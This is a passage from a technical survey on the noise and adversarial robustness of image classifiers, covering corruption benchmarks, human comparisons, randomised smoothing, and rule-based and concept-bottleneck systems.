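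The rules match the network only on masked copies of one image, in which every patch is either intact or fully replaced, so they do not describe how the network responds to small pixel changes. Cheng and colleagues, for example, replace a patch with the average colour of all pixels in all the images. A slightly brighter patch is neither intact nor masked, so the rules assign it no score. If we treat it as intact, the rules predict no change.

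Two networks can have identical rules and react quite differently to a small change. Suppose that the snout patch is a single pixel of brightness *a*, which is 0.9 in the original image and 0.5 when masked. Take the network from the example above and build a second one by adding this term to its score:

−1,000 · (*a* − 0.9) · (*a* − 0.5).

The added term is zero when *a* is 0.9 or 0.5, so both networks have the same scores on all four masked copies, and therefore the same possible lists of rules. Brightening the snout from 0.9 to 0.91 changes the added term to −1,000 × 0.01 × 0.41 = −4.1. If the first network's score stays near 5, the second network's score falls to about 0.9.

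The slightly brighter picture has its own masked copies, and a new list of rules would match the second network's scores on those too. Comparing the two lists would show that the rules had changed, but only after someone had run the network on the brighter picture, which already gives its new score.

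## How much noise trained image classifiers tolerate

Noise tolerance can mean that a classifier is accurate on noisy images, that it loses little accuracy as noise increases, or that it keeps giving the same answer. A network can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so whether it counts as tolerant depends on the measure used.

### Accuracy, decline and flipped answers

The simplest test is to add increasingly strong noise to the same images and record the accuracy at each level. *HOLE* (2025) reports results for CIFAR-10 photographs with Gaussian noise, which adds a random number from a bell curve to each pixel value. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 63.0%, and a vision transformer's fell from 96.0% to 91.5%.

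Scores for different kinds of damage are harder to combine, because fog may hide an object that a change in brightness leaves visible. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this in ImageNet-C, their set of fifteen corruptions at five levels of severity. For each corruption, they add up a network's error rates at the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet. This ratio, called the corruption error, is 100% for AlexNet by definition and averages 76.7% for ResNet-50 over the fifteen types.

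A network can improve its corruption error just by being more accurate on all images. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts each network's error rate on clean images before dividing. Suppose AlexNet's error rate rises from 44% on clean photographs to an average of 80% in fog, and a newer network's rises from 24% to 60%. The newer network has a corruption error of 60/80 = 75%, but its relative corruption error is (60 − 24)/(80 − 44) = 100%, because fog raises both error rates by 36 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested real networks and found that corruption error fell substantially from AlexNet to ResNet, while relative corruption error hardly changed.

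Their second benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures how steady a network's answers are. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames that differ slightly, for example by sliding the picture one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of successive pairs of frames on which the network changes its answer, so three changes in 31 frames, which make 30 pairs, give 10%. Random noise in one frame is unrelated to the noise in the next, so for noise the benchmark compares each frame with the clean photograph instead.

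The flip probability ignores the correct label. A classifier that labels every image "dog" never flips, and its relative corruption error is about zero because its accuracy is too low to fall much further. When read without accuracy, both measures favour excessive invariance.

### Scaling the noise to the data

The strength of the noise in such tests is usually a matter of convention. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, derive it from the data instead. They take the smallest distance between two images of different classes and use half of it as the largest change to any value. For CIFAR-10 this is 0.106, or 27 of the 255 brightness steps. They then change every value by a random amount within that limit and calculate

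MSCR = (accuracy with noise − accuracy without noise) / accuracy without noise.

MSCR stands for minimal separation corruption robustness. The *r*-separation result of Yang and colleagues implies that some classifier could label all the noisy images correctly at this noise level, so a negative MSCR measures a loss that is avoidable in principle. The table gives averages over 20 runs for a residual network trained with different amounts of noise.

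| Largest change in training | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise of 0.106 | MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 59.3% | −35.4% |
| 0.05 | 90.4% | 83.8% | −7.3% |
| 0.07 | 88.6% | 88.3% | −0.4% |
| 0.106 | 86.1% | 88.2% | +2.5% |
| 0.15 | 82.0% | 84.2% | +2.7% |

The network in the last row has the best MSCR, but it is less accurate, with or without noise, than the one trained at 0.07. MSCR can be positive because noise sometimes corrects an error. Siedel and colleagues cite earlier evidence that misclassified images tend to lie closer to a decision boundary than correctly classified ones, so in a robust network noise may correct more errors than it causes.

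The noise level of 0.106 depends on a single pair of images, so one picture stored twice with different labels, as in SVHN, would reduce it to zero. Class separation gives the test a clear meaning, but it doesn't predict where a network will start to fail. The accuracy of the network trained without noise fell steadily, from 84.1% at a noise level of 0.05 to 76.7% at 0.07 and 37.5% at 0.15, with no sudden drop at 0.106, where the classes could start to overlap.

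### Networks and people in 2018

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) made the standard early comparison between networks and people in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They degraded photographs in twelve ways, including noise, blur, low contrast and rotation, and collected 82,880 answers from people in a laboratory. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a meaningless pattern that limited further processing in the brain. People and networks chose from the same 16 everyday classes, such as "dog" and "chair", so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

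Three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs did about as well as people when only the colours changed. People did better on all the other degradations, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for noise, blur and rotation. The networks' errors also became lopsided. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every image a bottle, while people still spread their answers fairly evenly over the classes.

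Geirhos and colleagues then trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch on degraded pictures. Each copy clearly outperformed people on the degradation it was trained on, but this skill seldom carried over to other degradations. One copy was trained on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Its accuracy was close to chance on uniform noise, which adds a random number within fixed limits to each pixel. The two kinds of noise look similar to people, although there are no formal human results for salt-and-pepper noise.

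More varied training did not solve the problem. A network trained on eight conditions at once did well on all eight, but when the researchers left out one of the two types of noise, accuracy on that type was only 11–14%. A network trained on the missing type exceeded 70%. ResNet-50 could therefore learn to recognise objects in either type of noise, but its ability to do so depended on the particular noise in its training set.

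### Architecture, data and training

Later studies often found that vision transformers lose less accuracy under noise than convolutional networks. *HOLE* found a large gap when salt-and-pepper noise replaced 10% of pixels. Its ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 10.0%, no better than guessing among ten classes, while its vision transformer's accuracy was 62.0%. But the transformer was also more accurate on clean images, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of its design from that of its training.

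*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) tried to isolate individual causes of robustness to noise. It tested 1,174 publicly available networks on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise, and compared pairs of networks that differ in one respect. It judged robustness mainly by comparing a network's rank on clean and noisy images, so a network that is 50th on clean images and 20th on noisy ones counts as relatively robust.

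They conclude that transformers tolerate more noise if they divide the picture into larger patches. The table shows three transformers with different patch sizes. The figures for accuracy lost, in percentage points, were added for this report.

| Patch width | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Points lost | Places gained in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 85.8% | 73.5% | 12.3 | 27 |
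| 16 pixels | 84.5% | 71.2% | 13.3 | 65 |
| 32 pixels | 80.7% | 65.3% | 15.4 | 327 |

The network with the largest patches gained the most places in the ranking, but it was the least accurate under noise and lost the most points. It started at 719th, so it had far more room to rise than the network that started at 145th. Two versions trained only on the standard ImageNet set, with patches of 16 and 32 pixels, lost almost the same number of points, 16.9 and 16.5. For these transformers, the advantage of large patches comes mostly from measuring change in rank rather than points lost.

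The evidence on image size is better. In all twelve pairs of transformers that differ only in input image size, the one with the smaller input lost fewer points of accuracy to noise. Kim and colleagues explain that properly shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels much of the noise.

Researchers tested the effect of averaging by changing one step near the start of ResNet-50. The standard network keeps the largest value in each small window (max pooling), and the modified one keeps the average. If each of four values contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of 0.1. Max pooling also adds an upward bias, because the largest of the four tends to be a value that noise has increased. With averaging, accuracy on noisy test images rose on all five data sets, from 27.3% to 43.1% for aircraft and from 41.8%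 to 49.3% for pets, but only from 26.1% to 26.8% for birds. Because the researchers trained both versions themselves and changed only the pooling, the difference comes from the architecture. Averaging also weakens any detail that is only one pixel wide, which matters if that detail decides the label.

Training can matter more than any of these design choices. Three of the transformers have the same architecture and training images but different training recipes. Their accuracy under noise was 60.9%, 71.2% and 74.5%, a much wider spread than their 81.8% to 85.1% on clean images. More data may help too. With a similar recipe, the same architecture scored 62.2% under noise after training on standard ImageNet and 71.2% after first training on the larger ImageNet-21k. The second network also had an extra stage of training, so the data may not account for the whole gain.

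#### A weakness in how CLIP networks read pixels

CLIP networks learn to match pictures from the web with their captions. They did worse under noise than transformers of the same size trained on labelled images, and Kim and colleagues trace much of the gap to how the images are prepared. Before processing an image, a network subtracts a constant from each pixel value and divides the result by another constant. The transformers trained on labels divide by 0.5 and CLIP divides by about 0.26, so the same pixel noise is up to 1.91 times as large in CLIP's input as in theirs.

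When the researchers retrained CLIP networks on photographs of pets using the divisor 0.5, accuracy under noise rose from 70.2% to 77.3% in one version and from 54.0% to 75.6% in another. The divisor therefore affects noise tolerance, but it doesn't account for the whole gap, since a transformer trained on labels reached 92.6% with the same divisor and the same pet photographs.

### Large models on unfamiliar distortions

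Good scores on ImageNet-C no longer show that a network can handle unfamiliar damage, because a model trained on a large collection of web images has probably seen the test's effects before. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital effects in one such collection, LAION-400M.

They therefore designed six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web:

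- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small photographs of matching colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the picture and its colour channels sideways.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture with short coloured strokes.
- Checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.
- Shapes covers the picture with circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers it with patches from other photographs.

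These large changes to the image are not noise in the narrow sense, but they test whether tolerance extends to unfamiliar kinds of damage. The networks of 2018 lacked that broader tolerance. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, two chatbots that accept images, and 19 people, who gave 11,400 answers. Each picture had one of 16 possible labels. The table shows average accuracy over five levels of intensity.

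| | All six | Mosaic | Glitched | Lines | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G (transformer) | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 53.6% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL (convolutional) | 54.8% | 53.0% | 71.8% | 53.4% | 77.4% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 19.9% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 18.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 45.4% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% |
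| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 43.6% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% |
| Best person on each distortion | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% |

The best models now match or beat people overall, reversing the 2018 result. The size of their lead depends on the mix of distortions, because the best people beat EVA-G on mosaic, glitched and lines, and the models' advantage comes from the other three. Even the weakest versions of shapes and stickers hide more than 60% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that models use what remains of the background, so a model that correctly labels a hidden boat may be recognising the water around it.

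The results also count against a simple division between transformers and convolutional networks. ConvNeXt-XXL, which was trained on web images, scored almost 35 points more than ResNet-50, although both are convolutional. It was only 2.5 points behind a large transformer also trained on LAION images. The networks differ in size, training data and many design details, so the study cannot show which of these matters most. It also doesn't establish what current chatbots can do, because GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 50.2%, both date from 2024.

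Li and colleagues retrained a large transformer on images with exactly these distortions to check that the pictures still contained enough information. Its accuracy on vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%. As in 2018, a classifier trained on the exact distortion was far more accurate than people, so human accuracy is not an upper limit on what a classifier can extract from a damaged picture.

#### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

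Two classifiers can be equally accurate and fail on different pictures. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where two classifiers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pictures. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. It is 1 when they fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 when they agree no more than chance predicts.

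Between models and people, κ was mostly between 0.15 and 0.45, about the same range as for older networks, so the best models have become more accurate without making more human-like mistakes. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, had already argued that matching people's accuracy does not make a network a good model of human vision. In practice, a classifier's errors under noise may fall on pictures that look easy.

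### Training on noisy images

The most direct way to make a classifier more tolerant of noise is to add fresh noise to the training images while keeping their labels. The network can then lower its loss only by using features that remain detectable under the noise.

Siedel and colleagues found that training with changes of up to 0.07 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy at the 0.106 noise level from 59.3% to 88.3%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by three percentage points. Very weak noise may not reduce clean accuracy. Training with changes of up to 0.01 gave a clean accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 91.7% without noise, although 20 runs were too few to rule out chance. In a simpler task with only two numbers per input and 1,200 runs, moderate training noise more than halved the error rate on clean data, a statistically significant result.

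The best level of training noise can differ from the level expected in use. With noise of up to 0.15 in the test images, the network trained at 0.106 scored 86.1% and the one trained at 0.15 scored 85.4%. When the test noise was low, training with slightly more noise than the test contained worked best.

The narrow benefit that Geirhos and colleagues found also appears in newer networks. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with either Gaussian noise or blur. Training on either distortion helped the network with that distortion but made little difference to its performance on the other or on clean photographs. The training was brief, which may explain why it did so little harm.

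Training with noise can also make networks more resistant to worst-case perturbations. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) describes networks trained with correlated injected noise. Combining this with ordinary Gaussian noise on the images gave better resistance than either method alone, especially to large perturbations. Accuracy on clean images again fell as the injected noise became stronger.

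### Taking a vote over noisy copies

Training with noise usually helps, but it guarantees nothing about a particular image. Randomised smoothing, which does provide a guarantee, makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise to each, runs an existing classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let *p* be the probability that the classifier gives the winning answer for a noisy copy. If *p* is more than one half, the result of the vote cannot change under any perturbation with an ℓ2 size smaller than

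*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left, which is 1.28 for *p* = 0.9. Noise of 0.25 and a 90% vote give a certified radius of 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this guarantee in 2019.

To see why it holds, we can picture the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the image, which moves as a whole when the image is perturbed. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to the movement separates the winning answer from all others. If 90% of the copies are on the winner's side, the cloud's centre is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.32, from the boundary. A perturbation of size 0.2 straight towards the boundary leaves the centre 0.12, or 0.48 standard deviations, away, so the winner keeps 68% of the votes. The winner loses its majority only when the centre reaches the boundary. The argument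 doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it applies equally to a network and to a network followed by a rule.

In practice, a program has to estimate *p* from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies give the same answer, one can be 99% confident that *p* is at least about 0.88, which reduces the radius to 0.29. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the certified radius is only about 0.65 at the same confidence.

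These radii are small compared with the noise. In a CIFAR-10 image, noise of 0.25 per value has an ℓ2 size of about 14, more than forty times the certified radius of 0.32. The gap reflects the √*d* ratio between random and worst-case perturbations. The 0.32 radius allows every value to change by only about 1.5 brightness steps, compared with the usual ℓ∞ limit of eight.

#### The cost when a small detail decides the label

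The vote depends on the classifier's answers on noisy copies, so the classifier normally needs training on strong noise, which lowers its accuracy on clean images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 is almost three times as strong as the heaviest training noise in the CIFAR-10 table, which already lowered accuracy by nearly ten points. Siedel and colleagues list randomised smoothing among the methods that significantly reduce accuracy on clean images.

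The guarantee also conflicts with fine distinctions between images. If two images with different correct labels are 0.4 apart, the vote cannot label both correctly and certify a radius of 0.32 for each, because the certified zones would overlap. At least one image must have a narrower winning margin or the wrong label.

Smoothing can even make a correct answer wrong. Suppose a predicate detects a tiny loop by checking that eight particular pixels are all brighter than 0.5. If the pixels are fully white, each stays above 0.5 in 97.7% of the noisy copies, and all eight do so in 83%, so the vote detects the loop. If the pixels have a brightness of only 0.6, each stays above 0.5 in 66% of the copies, and all eight do so in just 3%. The original predicate detects this faint loop, but the smoothed version rejects it with 97% of the vote. By the formula, that wrong answer has a certified radius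 of about 0.46, larger than the radius for the correct answer in the example with a 90% vote.

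## Experiments comparing networks with and without rules

A fair test of a rule compares two systems that differ only in whether they use it. Richards and colleagues came close to this by processing images with the same network in both systems and changing only the final stage, which was learned in one and a fixed program in the other. Other experiments change several things at once, so it is harder to tell what the rule contributes.

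### A learned or a fixed final stage

In the digit tasks, each example has two, three or five MNIST images. One task is to add the digits, and the other is to count the 3s and 4s. A small convolutional network processes each image. In the plain system, two further layers learn to turn the network's outputs into the answer, while in the rule-based system a Scallop program does the adding or counting. Both systems learn only from the correct sum or count, without labels for individual digits.

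To measure sensitivity, Richards and colleagues searched for worst-case perturbations, using full knowledge of both the network and the program. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of a system's accuracy that the perturbations remove:

(accuracy without attack − accuracy under attack) / accuracy without attack.

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the attack success rate is 25%. The table covers the rule-based versions in which Scallop keeps the three most likely combinations (*k* = 3). The last two columns can be calculated from the others. The ℓ∞ limit was 0.03, except for the leaves, where it was 0.007.

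| Task | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, rule | Attack success, plain | Attack success, rule | Accuracy under attack, plain | Accuracy under attack, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98.4% | 98.6% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| Sum of three digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 18.1% | 6.6% | 79.9% | 91.3% |
| Sum of five digits | 28.3% | 96.3% | 99.1% | 10.4% | 0.3% | 86.3% |
| 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% | 98.1% | 31.4% | 9.0% | 66.9% | 89.3% |
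| CIFAR-10 | 77.2% | 71.3% | 97.2% | 94.3% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Leaves | 86.3% | 81.8% | 60.0% | 70.5% | 34.5% | 24.1% |
| Pathfinder | 72.6% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 99.0% | 20.8% | 0.7% |

On sums of three digits, the two systems are almost equally accurate before the attack, but the attack removes nearly three times as large a share of accuracy from the plain system as from the one with rules.

The gap is much larger for sums of five digits, but it is weak evidence about sensitivity because the plain network never learned the task well. Its accuracy is 28.3%, compared with 6% for always answering 22, one of the two most common sums. But a network that is usually wrong probably has narrow margins when it is right, so an attack can easily change its correct answers. Counting 3s and 4s is a better five-image test because there are only six possible answers and both systems learn the task well. The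 rule still reduces attack success on this test, from 31.4% to 9.0%.

#### Why the rule helps with digits

The rule-based system's results on sums fit a simple model in which the attack spoils each digit independently with probability *q*, so its success rate on *n* digits is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The measured rates for two, three and five digits all imply a *q* of 2.2% or 2.3%. The plain system does not fit this model, because its implied *q* rises from 4.1% for two digits to 6.4% for three. In the counting task, the plain system's implied *q* rises from 2.7% for two digits to 7.3% for five, while the rule-based system's stays between 1.5% and 1.9%.

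One plausible reason is that, with the rule, an attack must change the reading of at least one digit, whereas with a learned final stage, slight shifts from all the images can add up. Richards and colleagues also blame the learned stage, which has to handle more inputs as the number of images grows.

Two results count against the possibility that the attack failed against the rule-based system because the program gave the search poor guidance. First, the same kind of search removed nearly all the accuracy of the rule-based CIFAR-10 system. Second, the rule helped against everyday corruptions, which involve no search. Fifteen types of corruption removed an average of 48.3% of the plain system's accuracy on three-digit sums and 35.3% of the rule-based system's.

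The rule also leaves the network with less to learn. Richards and colleagues repeated the three-image tasks with less training data. In the counting task, the plain system's attack success fell from 26.7% with a twentieth of the data to 12.0% with a quarter and 10.0% with all of it. The rule-based system's attack success was 9.5% with a twentieth of the data. A plain network can therefore get part of the rule's benefit from more examples. A gap remained with the full data set, however, because the rule-based system's attack success fell to 4.5%.

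### Rules over concepts in photographs and leaves

On CIFAR-10, deriving the class from a table of eleven concepts lowered accuracy from 77.2% to about 71%, and 94–97% of attacks succeeded whichever value of *k* the researchers used. They write that the plain network was still more accurate under attack, but they report accuracies of 2.2% for the plain network and 1.9–4.1% for the four rule-based versions, all close to zero. The plain network was more accurate on corrupted photographs, at 62% compared with 55–58% for the rule-based versions.

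Some classes in the table of concepts differ by only one concept, so a perturbation that flips one well-chosen predicate can change the class. A dog has only two of the eleven concepts, "is animal" and "is mammal". Adding "has hooves" gives a horse, and adding "has retractable claws" gives a cat. A car becomes a plane if it has wings, a truck if it has a trailer and a ship if it has no wheels.

But one wrong digit also changes a sum, so this cannot be the only difference between the tasks. The attack on digits was also weak, since 0.03 is less than a third of the usual limit for MNIST but almost exactly the usual limit for CIFAR-10. At that size, the network could still classify most digits correctly, which gave the rule mostly correct inputs. A rule helps little when the attack corrupts most of its inputs.

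The leaf task has five shapes, six margins and four textures, all visible in the picture, but only 40 images per class. Every attack succeeded when the limit on pixel changes was 0.03, so Richards and colleagues reduced it to 0.007, less than two brightness steps. Attacks then succeeded 60.0% of the time against the plain network and between 67.9% and 78.6% of the time against the rule-based versions. Using visible, sensible features did not make the system more robust to these attacks. On corrupted leaves, the best rule-based version had 61.6% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for the plain network. Richards and colleagues give no measure of how much these results would vary with retraining, so small differences mean little.

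### A correct rule with meaningless predicates

A Pathfinder image shows two dots and several dashed curves, and the task is to decide whether a curve connects the dots. In the rule-based system, the network estimates the probability that each of 1,024 positions contains a dot and that each of 1,984 pairs of neighbouring positions is connected. The program answers "yes" if a chain of connected positions joins two dots.

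Richards and colleagues plotted these predicates over the images and found that they did not match the dots and curves. The network produced nearly the same small circuit in the same place for every image, and switched a single dot on or off.

Suppose the network always reports a dot at position A and a chain of connections from A to B. It also reports a dot at B if the patterns it has learned point to "yes", but not otherwise. The program then correctly derives "yes" or "no" from these reports, but the predicate "there is a dot at B" now means "the answer is yes", so the network has done the whole task and the rule adds nothing. This explains why the two systems were almost equally accurate, at about 73% on a task where guessing gives about 50%.

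Such a solution is called a reasoning shortcut. It can arise because training corrects only the final answer, and a single yes or no barely constrains 3,008 predicates. Sums of digits constrain the predicates much more, because the value assigned to a 3 has to give the right total when added to every other digit.

Attacks succeeded 97.1% and 99.0% of the time on the two shortcut versions, compared with 71.3% on the plain network. Richards and colleagues conclude that shortcuts and vulnerability to attack are closely related. The evidence for this is thin because both rule-based versions took the shortcut, leaving no version with meaningful predicates for comparison. The search also ran for only ten steps, compared with 100 for the digits, and a longer one might have found more errors in the plain network.

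Plotting the predicates revealed the shortcut, which accuracy alone would not have shown. This is an advantage of the rule-based design, although it helps only if someone inspects the plots. Richards and colleagues suggest training methods that reward different predicates for different images, but did not test them.

### The dispute over concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model is a network that first predicts named concepts, such as "white wings", and then computes the label only from those. The final step is often a weighted sum rather than a logical rule. Researchers disagree about whether the bottleneck makes a network more robust, and *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) summarises both sides. Sinha and colleagues argued in 2023 that concept predictions are often unstable and give an attacker an additional target. Rasheed and colleagues reported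 in 2024 that concept bottleneck models kept more of their accuracy than ordinary networks under weak to moderate attacks.

The results disagree partly because the attacks had different targets. According to Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Rasheed and colleagues attacked the predicted class, while Sinha and colleagues attacked the predicted concepts. The same model can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, if a perturbation makes a model miss a bird's white wings but the remaining concepts still point to the right species, the concept attack has succeeded even though the predicted class is unchanged.

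#### Testing changes to generated pictures

Zhang and colleagues tried to resolve the dispute by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with a concept bottleneck model built on the same type of network. They tested both on pictures from a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into concept values and then into an image. This allowed two kinds of change:

- Move the list of random numbers by a set ℓ2 distance, which alters the picture gradually.
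- Flip some of the concepts at random, for example from absent to present, before the generator draws the picture.

One generator produced images of birds from the 200 species in the CUB collection, using 15 concepts. Another produced images of the ten classes in RIVAL-10, such as trucks and dogs, using 18 concepts. The researchers kept only images that both classifiers had labelled the same way, and measured how often each classifier's label changed.

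The table shows results for birds. The last column gives the corrected p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce a difference at least this large if the two models were equally stable. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

| Change | Answers changed, ordinary network | Answers changed, bottleneck | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers moved by 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0.098 |
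| Random numbers moved by 0.1 | 42.2% | 46.6% | 0.086 |
| Random numbers moved by 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 0.098 |
| One concept flipped | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0.098 |
| Two concepts flipped | 58.4% | 60.9% | 0.073 |
| Five concepts flipped | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.032 |
| Ten concepts flipped | 90.0% | 90.4% | 0.098 |

The bottleneck model changed its answer more often in all nine settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, including two not shown here. All nine differences were significant before correction for multiple tests, but only the difference for five flipped concepts was significant afterwards. Without correction, nine independent tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Zhang and colleagues used a standard correction that multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next smallest by eight, and so on.

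Even this result is less secure than its p-value suggests, because the five measurements behind each comparison came from overlapping samples of the same pool of pictures. The measurements show how much the result depends on the choice of pictures, but not whether it would hold if someone retrained the two models.

A changed answer may also be right. Bird species differ in details such as the colour of a wing, so flipping five of fifteen concepts could turn one species into another. Zhang and colleagues took the original answer as the reference and did not check whether it was still correct for the altered picture. A model that changes its answer more often could therefore be too sensitive or better at detecting changes that matter.

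On RIVAL-10, the two models hardly differed. Moving the random numbers changed almost no answers, and flipping ten concepts changed 6.2% of the ordinary network's answers and 6.1% of the bottleneck model's.

#### Guarantees and worst cases

Zhang and colleagues also used randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies described earlier, but added the noise to the generator's random numbers or concepts instead of the pixels. At a noise level of 0.10 in the random numbers, the vote gave the original label for 81.7% of bird pictures with the ordinary network and 77.2% with the bottleneck. The average certified radius was 0.103 for the ordinary network and 0.092 for the bottleneck.

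With either model, flipping concepts at random certified a tolerance of even one flipped concept for fewer than 1% of correctly labelled bird pictures. On RIVAL-10, both models tolerated about three flips on average at the highest noise level.

A search for worst-case changes gave a different ranking. The table shows the share of bird pictures that kept their label under attack.

| Attack | Size | Ordinary network | Bottleneck |
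|---|---|---|---|
| On the random numbers | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| On the random numbers | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| On the concept values | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| On the concept values | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

The bottleneck did better when the attack changed the random numbers and worse when it changed the concepts. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the earlier disagreement, because a bottleneck can filter out irrelevant variation but also depends heavily on its concepts. The results fit that explanation, but they acknowledge that they did not attack pixels, so the experiment doesn't test it on ordinary photographs. They also studied only bottlenecks added to an already trained network, and models trained with concepts from the start may behave differently.

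Their practical advice is that concept bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes are similar. When they added classes resembling the original ten to RIVAL-10, the ResNet-50 bottleneck tended to change its answer slightly less often than the ordinary network under gradual changes. But the ranking reversed when they used DenseNet-161, another convolutional network. With ten similar classes added, moving the random numbers by 0.5 changed 9.1% of the ordinary DenseNet's answers and 12.2% of the bottleneck's. Whether the advice holds therefore depends on the network as well as the classes.

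### What neural probabilistic circuits guarantee

Chen and Zhao studied the final stage mathematically. In a neural probabilistic circuit, a network reads several attributes of a picture, such as the colour, shape and symbol of a traffic sign. A second part, the probabilistic circuit, has learned from data how often each class occurs with each combination of attributes. The system combines the two:

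P(class | image) = Σ P(attributes | image) · P(class | attributes),

where the sum runs over all combinations of attributes. This has the same form as the formula for adding two digits, with learned probabilities in place of arithmetic.

To measure how far a perturbation moves a list of probabilities, Chen and Zhao use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the network's probabilities for red and blue change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2. They prove that

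change in class probabilities ≤ change in the probabilities of attribute combinations ≤ sum of the changes for each attribute.

Each term is the largest change that an allowed perturbation can cause, averaged over images. The proof assumes that the attributes are independent given the image. If an attack can change the colour probabilities by up to 0.2 and the shape probabilities by up to 0.1, it can change the class probabilities by at most 0.3.

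The first inequality holds because the rule divides the probability of each combination of attributes among the classes in fixed proportions, so changes can cancel out but cannot grow. This is true whatever the proportions are, so the argument also applies to the addition rule and to any other fixed rule that combines probabilities this way.

Chen and Zhao conclude that the circuit has no effect on robustness, which they say depends only on the network that reads the attributes. The theorem proves only that the circuit cannot make the change in probabilities larger. The circuit passes on every change if each combination of attributes has its own class, and none if all combinations share one class. Its design therefore still affects robustness, as the comparison of parity, majority and AND showed for random errors.

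The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the predicted class stays the same. If the top two classes have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, a change of slightly more than 0.05 in each is enough to reverse their order. If an attack can make the network completely misread an attribute, the limit on the change in probability is 1, which allows any change.

#### Correcting misread attributes

Chen and Zhao then changed how the system combines its two parts so that it can correct errors. Suppose a no-entry sign has the attributes red, circle and slash, and an attack makes the network classify it as blue. No sign in the data is blue with a circle and a slash, so the original system gives this combination little weight for "no entry". The new version assigns it to the nearest class, which is still "no entry".

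This is the error-tolerant rule suggested earlier for the CIFAR-10 concepts. If combinations from different classes always differ in at least *d* attributes, the rule can correct up to (*d* − 1)/2 misread attributes, rounded down. For example, it can correct two if *d* is 5. It would not help there, because some of the CIFAR-10 classes differ in only one attribute.

A further theorem seems to prove that the new version is much more robust. It assumes that a perturbation can change each attribute's probabilities by only a limited factor. Let α be the largest relative change this allows in the probability of any combination. The upper bound on the change in class probabilities is α for the new version, and α times half the number of combinations for the original. With five digits, there are 100,000 combinations, so the original's bound is 50,000 times as large.

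However, the second limit is far looser than it needs to be. If no combination's probability changes by more than a fraction α of its value, the absolute changes add up to at most α, because the probabilities add up to 1. The total variation distance is half this sum, so the original version also has a limit of α/2. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the new version is better, and the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

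#### Results on specially built tasks

All the models in those experiments were at least 98.5% accurate on unaltered images. On sums of five digits, an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.11 on one digit reduced the original circuit's accuracy to below 40%, while the error-correcting version stayed above 80%. Both circuits were more robust than two other concept bottleneck models on the digit sums and on a set of altered portraits.

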